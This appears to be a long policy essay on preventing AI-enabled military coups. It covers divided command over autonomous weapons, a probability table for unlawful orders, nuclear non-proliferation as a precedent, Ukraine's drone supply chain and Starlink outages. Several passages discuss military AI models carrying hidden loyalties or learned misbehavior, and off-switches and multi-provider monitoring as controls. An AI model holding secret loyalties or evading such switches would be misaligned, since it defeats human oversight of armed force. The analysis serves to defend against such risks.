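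To prevent coups, established democracies rely mostly on soldiers believing that a coup would be wrong. When people asked in November 2020 whether President Trump might stay in office by force, De Bruin told Hamilton College that he would need the military, and that militias, street gangs and friendly local police would not be enough. She thought the most important barrier was the military's professional ethics, including its norm against interfering in politics. Political scientists have argued since the 1950s about whether professionalism keeps armies obedient. Samuel Huntington thought a professional army would obey civilians, while others replied, as Jin recounts, that without effective constraints it can also overthrow them.

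Democracies also divide legal authority over their armed forces. In the United States, Congress controls the military's budget, courts can rule that an order is unlawful, and governors command their states' National Guard units. Governors' control is limited, because the president can call those units into federal service and then command them along with the army.

Legal authority also depends on other people finding its use reasonable. Forethought gives the example of a supreme court that baselessly claims the powers of the legislature and the executive. The military would probably ignore the court, but a robot trained to defer completely to it would obey. An army that replaces soldiers with such robots loses a check that was never written into law, so the constitution protects people less even though its text is unchanged.

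One of Forethought's more speculative proposals would preserve some of that check by allowing autonomous weapons to fight abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and other AI systems, but never against the country's own people. If citizens rebelled, only human soldiers could respond. Forethought warns that the rule could have dangerous edge cases, and wants many independent teams to look for them before any deployment.

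### Dividing command over machines

Forethought's general rule is that no one person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. It suggests two ways to arrange this, one based on separate holdings and the other on a joint veto.

With separate holdings, the army keeps its existing chain of command and gives each junior officer a small group of machines. A general who wants to use a thousand robots then has to go through dozens of people, any of whom may refuse. This keeps the need for human cooperation that AI would otherwise remove, but gives up some of the speed that makes armies want autonomous weapons.

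With a joint veto, large groups of machines can act together, but several people must approve their orders. The number of approvals could rise with the importance of the decision, so that a routine patrol needs one and a new strategic objective needs many. A court could also have the power to veto unlawful orders.

Past coups give a reason to prefer the arrangement with more human officers. In De Bruin's cases, rival forces resisted mainly because their members had something to lose. Robots have no careers or pensions to protect, so putting two robot fleets under separate commands will not by itself make them rivals. The motive to resist has to come from their commanders, who will have it only if they have their own budgets, promotions and superiors. They have much less reason to resist if the same president appoints and can dismiss all of them.

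Forethought also wants every autonomous weapon to have a remote off-switch, hard-coded so that it would still work if the weapon's AI model had learned the wrong behavior or had a secret loyalty. But anyone who controlled all the switches could turn off the machines that might have stopped a coup, so control of the switches needs to be divided too. A commander who joins a coup won't switch off his own fleet, which is an argument for giving at least one other command a way to stop that fleet.

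### What nuclear weapons rules do and do not check

American nuclear forces already require several people to act together, but only at the lower levels of command. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and two officers must turn their keys at the same time to launch a missile. Coded locks prevent a crew from arming a weapon on its own. But the president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. The authorization codes confirm that the order is genuine, not that it is lawful or sane.

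These rules protect against a rogue crew or a thief. Protecting against a coup by a head of state would instead require extra signatures at the top of the chain of command. The usual argument for letting one person order a launch is that incoming missiles may leave only minutes to decide. This argument is much weaker for sending robots into a capital city, where taking an hour to find three more officials would rarely do harm.

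Rules on autonomous weapons mostly don't address how command of them is divided. The Pentagon's directive, as revised in January 2023, requires several senior officials to review certain new weapons before development and again before deployment, so approval is effectively shared. It also requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise human judgment over the use of force, but it doesn't limit how many weapons one person may command. Governments' consultations on autonomous weapons at the United Nations in New York in May 2025 produced no binding rules.

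### Five commands and one model

A short calculation shows how much division can help. Suppose five commands each hold a fifth of a country's armed robots, and each has a 20 percent chance of obeying an unlawful order. A plot succeeds if at least three of them obey. If the commands are independent, the probability is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

or about 5.8 percent. The three terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five obey. The numbers 10 and 5 count the ways to choose three or four commands out of five.

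Now suppose that all five fleets run the same AI model. An argument, a forged order or a hidden instruction that works on one will work on the others, so they all obey or all refuse. The plot then succeeds 20 percent of the time, the same as under a single command.

The benefit also depends on how many commands the plotters need. The table adds a legitimate order, which each command has a 90 percent chance of obeying.

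| Commands that must obey | Unlawful order succeeds | Legitimate order succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 67.2% | more than 99.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 26.3% | more than 99.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 91.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 59.0% |
| Any number, all running the same model | 20% | 90% |

If one command is enough to take the capital, dividing the force into five more than triples the risk, because the plotters have five chances to find a willing commander. This is a serious problem because small forces have sometimes been enough. It is less serious if the other four commands are willing and able to fight back, but that brings the danger of civil war that De Bruin found.

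Joint approval does better in the table, and the law can set how many approvals are required. Requiring three approvals out of five blocks most unlawful orders and almost no legitimate ones. A rule that requires all five approvals blocks nearly every unlawful order, but also about two in five legitimate ones, and an army that slow would soon look for ways around the rule.

All these figures assume that each command is more likely to refuse than to obey. If each had a 60 percent chance of obeying, there would be a 68 percent chance that at least three of the five obeyed, so dividing the force would be slightly worse than leaving it under one command.

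Real commands fall between fully independent and identical. Human officers influence one another, as in Singh's coordination game, so once two commands have obeyed, a third is more likely to follow. For machines, suppose that all five behave alike half the time and act independently the other half. The plot then succeeds 12.9 percent of the time, halfway between the 20 percent for identical commands and the 5.8 percent for independent ones, so half the benefit of dividing the force is lost.

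Buying military AI from several providers, as Forethought recommends, helps only if the providers don't all rely on one project's AI. Forethought wants several AI projects to supply both the systems that design weapons and the systems that pilot them. Rival projects could also supply AI to monitor one another's machines, if their AI systems have similar abilities. Neither safeguard would be possible if a government merged all leading AI work into one project.

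Freely available models give an army more models to choose from, and its inspectors can examine the weights directly. But five contractors who want to save money may all start from the same free model, and then share any flaws or hidden loyalties it has. If all its robots run the same model, an army gains very little protection by buying them from five factories and putting them under five generals. A buyer would need to know which model each contractor started from, who trained it and who can send it updates.

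## Nuclear material: controlling an input when the knowledge has spread

Nuclear weapons are the main precedent for controlling a material after the knowledge has spread. In the mid-1960s Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience and no access to secrets to design a bomb, and judged their design credible. For most governments that have wanted a bomb since then, designing it has been easier than getting the highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large, specialized plants to produce.

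### How the controls work

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Nearly every country has joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did.

A member without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration. They compare records, measure the material, seal containers, review camera footage and take environmental samples. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the full procedures start once uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, so they don't cover mines and ore mills. Inspectors can't stop a government from cheating, but the agency expects the risk of early detection to deter it, though it concedes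 that nobody can really measure this effect.

The IAEA aims to inspect often enough that nobody can divert a *significant quantity* of material between visits. A significant quantity is approximately the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms. For uranium, the agency counts only the uranium-235, and the amount is 25 kilograms in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235) and 75 kilograms in anything less enriched.

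These thresholds are partly political. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA used that figure, it would need about twice as many inspections, and it is chronically short of money. But if its thresholds are too high, a state could divert enough material for a weapon without being detected.

Export controls cover the equipment. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members, now 48 governments, agree on which goods need a license and on what conditions.

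This arrangement has the opposite weakness to a joint veto, because a buyer facing an export embargo needs only one willing seller. Suppose each supplier independently has a 95 percent chance of turning the buyer away. The embargo then holds about 86 percent of the time with three suppliers (0.95³), but only about 60 percent with ten. Denying a material to newcomers is therefore easiest when few suppliers control it.

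### Nine nuclear powers instead of twenty

In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. More than sixty years later there are nine: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

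Controls on material only partly explain why fewer countries built nuclear weapons than Kennedy had warned. His figures described what might happen if diplomacy failed, so they were more a warning than a prediction. West Germany and Japan had American protection, Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their programs, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. Many other countries never wanted the bomb. Controls on material also made the other measures easier, because a secret program took years, which left time for threats or bargaining.

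The regime has also failed badly several times. Iraq ran a secret program in the 1980s while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) noted that the aftermath of the 1991 Gulf War drew attention to the system's limits. Inspectors had mostly checked whether states' declarations were correct, and the IAEA now set out to check whether they were also complete. The resulting Additional Protocol of 1997 gives inspectors more information and access, but only in states that accept it.

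The export controls failed too. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch contractor to a European enrichment company, and took centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers back to Pakistan. He first used them for Pakistan's program. Later his network sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, using workshops and trading companies in several countries, some with weak export laws. In October 2003 American and allied officials diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts. The parts came from a factory in Malaysia, which was not an established supplier.

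In North Korea, inspections worked but nobody acted on them in time. The country joined the treaty in 1985, and in the early 1990s inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium accounts. A deal with the United States froze its reactor program in 1994. When the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty the next month and tested a bomb in October 2006. Other governments had almost four years' warning, but neither talks nor pressure stopped the test.

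### Iran at the end of 2026

In Iran, inspectors have lost track of the material itself. Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This contains roughly 264 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working, but that Tehran has not said what happened to the stockpile.

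Inspectors have never seen the enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan on June 12, 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

A second war began on February 28, 2026. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that the memorandum the two countries negotiated in June called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the deal gave inspectors access, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans for access (Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026)). By November the inspectors had regained access only to the undamaged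 Bushehr power plant, and Iranian lawmakers were debating whether to leave the treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

Iran argues that information from inspections could reach the United States, which sits on the IAEA's board, and help it plan attacks (EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026)). Iran has its own reasons to keep inspectors out, but the fear has some basis, since the United States and Israel had already bombed sites that inspectors used to visit. A register of the world's AI chips would raise the same problem, because attackers could use it to find targets.

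The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026, the first such referral in 20 years. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) calls the move largely symbolic, because China and Russia can veto sanctions. Any one of the five permanent members can block a punishment, so in this case the veto protects the state under suspicion.

### Preventing spread is different from preventing concentration

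The treaty limits how many states have nuclear weapons, but not how many weapons each of them may have, and it places much looser controls on them than on other states. The five recognized powers open only selected facilities to inspection, and the agreements with India, Israel and Pakistan cover only particular materials and sites, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The five are also exempt from the rthe rules they enforce as permanent members of the Security Council.

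Nuclear weapons remain highly concentrated. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2025 Russia had 5,459 of the world's 12,241 warheads and the United States had 5,177. The concentration index for all nine nuclear-armed states is about 3,800, equivalent to 2.6 equal-sized arsenals.

Preventing spread can conflict with preventing concentration. In 1946 the United States was the only country with the bomb, so the index was 10,000. It fell because the Soviet Union built its own bomb, with the help of stolen American secrets. Perfect controls on uranium in 1946 would have preserved the American monopoly, though whether that would have been safer is debatable.

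The regime has even less to do with who holds power inside a country. A safeguards agreement binds a state, and a general who overthrows its government takes over its nuclear material. Authorization codes may stop a rogue crew, but not a head of state. A similar regime for AI chips could keep them from terrorists and small groups of plotters. It would do little to stop a president or a company that already had plenty of chips, and it might help them by keeping rivals weak.

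Defenders of the treaty reply that it was a bargain. The nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament, and everyone kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology. If both promises had been kept, the treaty would eventually have reduced the concentration of nuclear weapons as well as their spread.

The promise of civilian use has been kept better than the promise of disarmament. About thirty countries run nuclear power plants, and most of them have no nuclear weapons. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986, mostly because the Cold War ended and Washington and Moscow made deals with each other. But no recognized nuclear power has given up its weapons, China is building more, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range warheads, expired in February 2026.

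The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, calls this a "disarmament deficit" in *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026). The NPT review conference in May 2026 ended in deadlock over Iran, after similar failures in 2015 and 2022. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the habit of letting one regional dispute decide the outcome. Members are also divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds that those divisions have continued since the conference.

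An AI version of the nuclear bargain would presumably offer computing power to countries that agreed not to build their own large data centers. The nuclear record suggests that countries that already had such centers would share the benefits more readily than they would give up their lead.

### The nuclear analogy for AI

The best-known case for the analogy is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief. The paper compares AI chips to uranium, which became the key to controlling nuclear weapons. It proposes that governments know where high-end chips are, monitor shipments and inventories, and build location features into the chips.

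They aim to keep chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. To restrain the great powers, they rely on the threat of sabotage against data centers, and they also advise states to secure their own supply of chips. So their version of non-proliferation, like the original, is designed to prevent spread and lets existing holders keep what they have.

The physical comparison is weaker for chips than for uranium, and weaker still for drones and robots.

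| | Weapons-usable nuclear material | Advanced AI chips | Drones | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian use | Small: some reactor fuel, research and medical isotopes | Very large: cloud services, science, business software | Large: filming, farming, inspection | Large: factories and warehouses |
| Ease of detection | Good at declared sites, poor at hidden ones | Good for big data centers, poor for single chips | Poor, since small workshops can assemble them | Good for large fleets, but software determines their purpose |
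| Producers | Fewer than 20 states | A few designers, mostly relying on one Taiwanese manufacturer | Hundreds of firms, many using Chinese parts | Many firms in several countries |
| Speed of production | Years to build a plant, then slow output | Years to build a factory, then millions a year | Weeks to set up a workshop, then millions a year worldwide | Hundreds of thousands a year, mostly factory arms |

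Chips most resemble uranium in how hard they are to make. The sharpest disagreement is about their civilian use, which readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten debated at length under a post on AI chip regulation. One reader wrote that the analogy fails because AI chips are "omni-use". AI chips are improved versions of things that billions of people already own, whereas no household needs to enrich uranium.

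Others replied that chips built for AI differ measurably from those in phones and gaming computers, so regulators could restrict only the AI chips. The line might be somewhat arbitrary, as many legal limits are. A skeptic answered that manufacturers would design chips to fall just below any limit, and that regulators would then widen the rule until it covered ordinary computers.

Even in nuclear regulation, a fixed limit attracts designs that stay just below it. Companies developing new reactors want fuel enriched to just under 20 percent, the level at which uranium counts as highly enriched. Moore cites a recent article by Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists on the proliferation potential of uranium below that level. The enrichment rule has not, however, spread to household goods.

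A bigger difficulty is that a threshold for chips would go out of date. Eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous today as it was in 1980, but the computing power needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, as improvements in models that run on consumer graphics cards show. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold to control the same capability, and each reduction would subject more ordinary computers to the controls.

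Leaks matter less in the long run for chips than for nuclear material. Iran's missing uranium will still be usable in a century, whereas a smuggled chip wears out or falls behind newer ones within several years. Chip controls could therefore recover from a failure that would be permanent for nuclear material, provided that nobody used the smuggled chips to seize power in the meantime.

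## Ukraine's drones, their Chinese parts and Starlink

George Orwell expected nuclear weapons to strengthen the few governments that could afford them. He argued in "You and the Atomic Bomb", an October 1945 essay in the magazine *Tribune*, that costly weapons tend to produce despotism, while cheap and simple ones give ordinary people a chance. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. He thought the musket had helped the American and French revolutions succeed because people could make it almost anywhere. He wrote that a simple weapon "gives claws to the weak", but only as long as the other side cannot counter it.

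The first-person-view (FPV) drone may be the nearest modern equivalent of the musket. It is a small aircraft with four propellers, which a soldier wearing video goggles usually flies straight into its target. In *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine credits these drones with 60 percent of Russian losses. A government at war has reasons to exaggerate, but both armies now rely heavily on drones. Ukraine is therefore the fullest test so far of whether a cheap weapon that many firms can make spreads power.

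### Millions of drones from hundreds of firms

In 2022 Ukraine made only about 3,000 to 5,000 drones and imported some 530,000, 97 percent of them from China, according to *Building the Arsenal*, an October 2025 study by the Snake Island Institute, a military research group in Kyiv. By 2025 the country was making most of its own drones. *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units* (Wall, 2026) reports Defense Ministry figures of more than 4 million drones in 2025 and a target of more than 7 million for 2026. The army received 3 million FPV drones in 2025, nearly two and a half times the 2024 number, according to *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025* (Hubina, 2025).

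Officials also quote larger numbers for capacity, meaning what the factories could make with enough funding and parts. In January 2026, the security council put capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year. TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026* reports that President Zelensky has since spoken of 10 million drones of all kinds, rising to 20 million. The headline presents the 10 million as output, but the article describes it as capacity.

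Counts of Ukraine's drone makers differ because they cover different things. Snake Island Institute estimates that Ukraine had 7 drone manufacturers in 2022, 87 in 2023 and more than 500 in 2024. The security council counts more than 160 that make FPV drones. OSW (2025), a Polish research center, counts new registrations of aircraft companies, nearly all of them in the drone business. These rose from 41 in 2022 to 183 in 2024. If the 160 FPV makers were all the same size, the concentration index would be about 63, on a scale where a monopoly scores 10,000. The true figure is higher because the makers range from small workshops to large factories, but probably few arms industries are spread across so many companies.

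Some FPV drones cost less than $500, according to *Drones* (Tollast 2025), a study for the British defense think tank RUSI. That price often leaves out labor, the explosive, the goggles and the pilot's control station. Many drones also miss. Tollast cites a typical success rate of 30 percent, and one heavily armored Russian tank reportedly took 60 drones to destroy in July 2025. Even so, 60 drones at $500 each cost $30,000, while one guided missile that can hit a tank beyond the operator's line of sight costs about $250,000.

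### The state pays and the units choose

In 2023 many Ukrainian brigades bought their own drones. Cities could give between 10 and 100 percent of their local income tax revenue to the military units registered there, which spent it at nearby workshops. Dozens of tiny firms grew from this spending, and soldiers could tell the makers directly what had gone wrong with their drones. The government ended the arrangement around the start of 2024 by redirecting the tax to the central budget.

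The state is now by far the largest buyer. Of the 3 million FPV drones in 2025, the Defense Ministry's procurement agency supplied 2.4 million, mostly under direct contracts with manufacturers. Another 200,000 came through DOT-Chain Defence, a digital platform that launched in late July 2025, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones*. Units choose drones on the platform and the ministry pays for them. In a separate scheme, units earn points for hits proven on video and exchange them for equipment. These schemes let front-line soldiers keep much of their say over which drones they get, although the money comes from the state.

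This limits how much having many factories disperses power. A firm with one large customer has to please it, and the ministry could close most of the industry by canceling contracts. The brigades come close to having separate arsenals, since they hold their own drones and often repair or modify them. But they all answer to one general staff, so they are not rivals in the way that divided armies are.

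### One small drone, part by part

Ukraine's drone industry depends on imports at nearly every stage before final assembly. A December 2025 study by Snake Island Institute and IRON, an association of Ukrainian defense firms, estimated how much of each part Ukraine makes. The second column below gives the results, as reported in *Americans Think These Are Cool Drones, But This Is China's Industry* (Suprun 2025). The estimates are for assembled modules, so a camera that a Ukrainian firm builds around a Chinese sensor counts as Ukrainian. The third column gives the known Chinese shares, which are not directly comparable because they measure different things.

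| Part | Made in Ukraine | China's share, where known |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | 85% | Unknown; Ukraine imports the carbon fiber |
| Motors | Up to 25% | More than 80% of the world's neodymium magnets |
| Battery | Many packs, but no cells | About 85% of world capacity for electric-car batteries |
| Flight controller | Up to 25% | All production of the usual video-overlay chip |
| Thermal camera | Up to 25% | About 90% of thermal cameras sold in Ukraine |
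| Radio and control links | 50–70% | Unknown; Ukraine imports most of the chips |
| Fiber-optic cable | Reels, but no fiber | About 60% of the world's optical fiber |

The *frame* is the easiest part to make. Ukrainian firms that used to produce plastic and aluminum goods now cut and mold frames, though some say Chinese ones would be cheaper.

An FPV drone usually has four motors, one for each propeller. Ukraine had no motor makers in 2023. By October 2025 one startup, Motor-G, was approaching 100,000 motors a month, probably more than any other drone-motor plant in Europe. But a target of 400,000 drones a month would require 1.6 million motors, of which Motor-G could supply about 6 percent. It also imports its magnets, copper wire and winding machines largely from China.

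Ukrainian workshops build *battery* packs from imported cells. They have more choice of suppliers than for most parts, because Samsung in South Korea and Molicel in Taiwan also sell suitable cells, and packs made with those cells cost about as much as foreign competitors' packs.

The *flight controller* is a circuit board that turns the pilot's commands into instructions for the motors. Ukrainian designers have found European and Japanese suppliers for its main processor and motion sensors. They have not found an affordable replacement for the AT7456E, a chip made only in China that displays speed, altitude and battery level on the pilot's video. Cheap Chinese parts are also hard to replace at a similar price, and each drone needs many of them. A Chinese power transistor costs 20 to 30 cents in bulk, while a comparable German or American one may retail for $1 to $1.50.

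Drones need a *thermal camera*, which detects heat, to attack at night. In *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?* (Kullab, 2026), Andrii Taganskyi, an executive at the camera maker Odd Systems, estimates that Ukraine needs 4 million thermal sensors a year. All of Europe makes about 600,000, or 15 percent of that. The lenses often use germanium, a metal produced mostly in China. Ordinary daytime cameras are also almost entirely foreign.

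Most drones receive commands and return video by *radio*. Ukrainian firms are fairly good at assembling these radio links, but enemy jamming can break them. A *fiber-optic* drone avoids jamming by communicating through a thin glass fiber that it unrolls behind it as it flies, sometimes for tens of kilometers.

Using optical fiber to avoid jamming has made both armies more dependent on China. Ukraine makes no optical fiber, and Russia's only factory, in Saransk, stopped producing after Ukrainian drones hit it in the spring of 2025, according to 404 Media's *War and data centers are driving up the cost*. Kyiv Post's *Price of Chinese Fiber-Optic Cable Doubles as Russia Doubles Down on Drones* reports that the price of standard Chinese fiber rose from $2.33 to $5.83 a kilometer between January 2025 and January 2026. Data centers for AI may have added to the demand. Drone makers later faced prices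 of $20 or even $30 a kilometer, according to Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones*. At $20 a kilometer, a 20-kilometer reel costs $400, nearly as much as a basic drone.

### What China has limited so far

DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, suspended direct sales to both Russia and Ukraine in April 2022. China's government restricted exports of larger long-range drones in 2023 and began requiring licenses for certain engines, infrared cameras and radio equipment. In September 2024 it added restrictions on flight controllers, frames, motors, radio modules and cameras. CSIS's *Why China's UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine's Negotiating Power* says these restrictions also applied to both Russia and Ukraine.

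These limits have made drones slower and more expensive to build, but have not stopped production. Some parts tripled in price by early 2024. In the Snake Island Institute's survey of 30 manufacturers, 12 reported delayed deliveries from China. Others bought through Poland, Vietnam or the United Arab Emirates. The founder of the drone maker Vyriy said this added only 1 or 2 percent to prices but took longer.

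The same rules formally apply to both sides, but Russia has had much better access. According to Tollast, China shipped $14.5 million worth of drones directly to Russia in the first half of 2024, 72 times the value of Ukraine's direct purchases. Russian buyers also have more money. Oleksandr Yakovenko, founder of the Ukrainian company TAF, was negotiating to buy the entire output of a Chinese factory that made about 100,000 motors a month when Russians bought the factory.

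Trade figures can exaggerate the difference between Russia's and Ukraine's supplies of Chinese fiber. Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force*, citing the Washington Post, reports that China shipped 328,000 miles of fiber to Russia in August 2025 and 72 miles to Ukraine. Seventy-two miles would fill about a dozen 10-kilometer reels. Yet Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026) reports that Ukraine's army received 374,000 fiber-optic drones through state contracts in 2025, and that deliveries in 2026 had reached 92 percent of that number by April. Nearly all their fiber must have come by other routes. A Kyiv Independent reporter found one Ukrainian maker using fiber it had bought through intermediaries, from boxes stamped as coming from China's Hubei province.

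The share of Ukraine's imported drone parts that came directly from China fell from nearly 90 percent at the start of 2024 to about 38 percent in the first half of 2025 and 28 percent in the first eight months of 2026. Kullab warns that many parts recorded as Polish or Czech were very likely made in China, so the actual fall is probably smaller. But some of the change is real. Vyriy bought nearly 90 percent of its components from China three years ago and now says that 70 to 80 percent are Ukrainian.

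Ukraine's tax rules slow the change. Drone makers pay no customs duty or value-added tax on imported finished parts, but Ukrainian parts makers pay both on their raw materials. Suprun reports that this often makes a Ukrainian part 10 to 20 percent more expensive.

Europe has also had to accept Ukraine's dependence on Chinese parts. CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine exposes how hard it is to build* (2026) reports that Kyiv obtained an exemption in August 2026 that lets it buy Chinese drone components. Hood's *Ukraine's Drone War Exposes An Uncomfortable Reliance On China* describes the exemption as a waiver of the European Union's procurement rules. If the EU had insisted on those rules, it would have imposed a partial embargo on its own ally.

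China has never tried a complete embargo on Ukraine, so nobody knows how well one would work. Yakovenko told Kullab that using only Western parts might make drones up to 60 percent more expensive and reduce output by about as much. A cut that large would reduce the 7 million drones planned for 2026 to about 2.8 million. Tollast thinks Chinese restrictions may not threaten Ukraine's use of drones in the near term, while the Snake Island Institute warns that China could destroy the industry's foundations by refusing export licenses. The institute is asking allies to invest in Ukrainian factories, which gives it a reason to stress the danger. Middlemen have got around China's limits so far, but China has not yet put much pressure on them.

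An embargo would work faster against FPV drones than against Orwell's muskets and rifles, because a rifle lasts for decades and most FPV drones fly once. Ukraine's 3 million FPV drones in 2025 averaged more than 8,000 a day, so an army that fights this way needs constant deliveries. A group planning a coup does not need them, because it can use a few hundred drones it already has.

### China, Ukraine and the United States compared

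No comparable count exists of all the drones each country makes. The best figures cover different years and different kinds of aircraft.

| Country | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| China | 70–80% of the world's commercial drones | DroneXL, 2026 |
| China | Reported military order for 1 million small drones by 2026 | Tollast, 2025 |
| Ukraine | More than 4 million drones made in 2025 | Wall, 2026 |
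| Ukraine | More than 7 million planned for 2026 | Wall, 2026 |
| United States | About 48,000 a year from three leading makers | Tollast, 2025 |

The first figure originated with the research firm Drone Industry Insights. DroneXL's *China vs. Ukraine* (2026) adds that Chinese components cost roughly a third as much as Western ones. Ukraine's 2025 output was more than 80 times that of the three American companies, though other American companies also make drones, and some of the three companies' drones are more elaborate. The US Army's 2026 budget request included kits of six FPV drones, a controller and goggles at $34,846 per kit, or about $5,800 per drone including the equipment. Tollast calculates that the small drones the British and American armies bought in 2025 would last only several days at Ukrainian rates of loss.

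American firms can make most of the parts. War on the Rocks' *At a Glance* (2026) counts 17 companies that produce flight controllers or their software and follow the government's rules against Chinese parts. The Pentagon has approved 67 complete drones and 135 parts suppliers, and recently closed a loophole that had allowed Chinese motors. According to the law firm Akin (2026), the Federal Communications Commission put all foreign-made drones and critical parts on a list that blocks approval of new models, but then granted exemptions. Under these rules, American makers have a protected market, but they still have to lower their costs and find materials.

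China has also used its position against Skydio, America's largest drone maker. Shortly before the US election of November 2024, it imposed sanctions on the company and cut off its battery supply. Skydio had to ration batteries, including to the US military.

Europe and the United States could build a full drone supply chain outside China, and Ukraine has shown how quickly assembly can grow. But Allan Evans, who runs the American drone company Unusual Machines, told Tollast that the hard part is making 10,000 identical motors at the right price, which Chinese factories have spent 30 years learning to do.

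### Starlink near Crimea and Kherson in 2022

Ukraine's communications depend even more heavily on a single foreign company, SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls. SpaceX runs Starlink, a satellite internet service. Soldiers connect to it through portable dishes, called terminals, to send messages, share live drone video and direct artillery. Operators also use Starlink to control Ukraine's sea drones and some of its larger bomber drones. According to Reuters, Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals by April 2025.

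Two episodes from 2022 are often confused. In the first, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones toward the Russian fleet in Crimea. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) said that Musk had secretly ordered engineers to switch off Starlink coverage near the Crimean coast, so the drones lost their connection and washed ashore. Musk replied that coverage there had not been active, and that he had refused an emergency request to turn it on because SpaceX would have become complicit in a major act of war. He later said that American sanctions had also prevented him from turning it on.

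Isaacson then corrected his account. He wrote that the Ukrainians had wrongly thought Starlink coverage reached Crimea, and that Musk had declined to extend it. The Washington Post corrected the extract it had published.

The second episode took place around the end of September 2022, while Ukraine was trying to retake the Kherson region. Reuters, citing three people familiar with the command, reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered Starlink coverage cut there and in some other areas that Russia had seized. Employees deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Ukrainian troops lost contact with one another, surveillance drones lost their connection, and an attempt to surround Russian forces in the town of Beryslav failed, according to Ukrainian sources. Ukraine retook the town later that autumn.

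SpaceX called the Reuters report inaccurate but did not say which parts were wrong. Musk had written in March 2025 that he would never turn off Ukraine's terminals. Reuters could not establish exactly when he gave the order or how long the outage lasted. It also could not establish why he gave the order, though some of its sources thought he feared Russian nuclear retaliation.

If both accounts are right, Musk refused to extend Starlink service near Crimea and withdrew it from soldiers who were already using it near Kherson, and Ukraine's government had no say in either decision. A withdrawal is much harder for an army to plan around than a refusal.

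The US government might also use Starlink as leverage. Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting Ukraine's access unless it signed a minerals deal. Musk said this was false.

### The list of approved terminals in 2026

The Russians used Starlink too, with terminals they had bought through other countries. By the winter of 2025–26 they were mounting some on attack drones, which made the drones hard to jam. Ukraine's defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked SpaceX for help in January 2026. The company first cut off terminals that were moving too fast to be on the ground. In early February it began limiting service in Ukraine to terminals on a Ukrainian government list.

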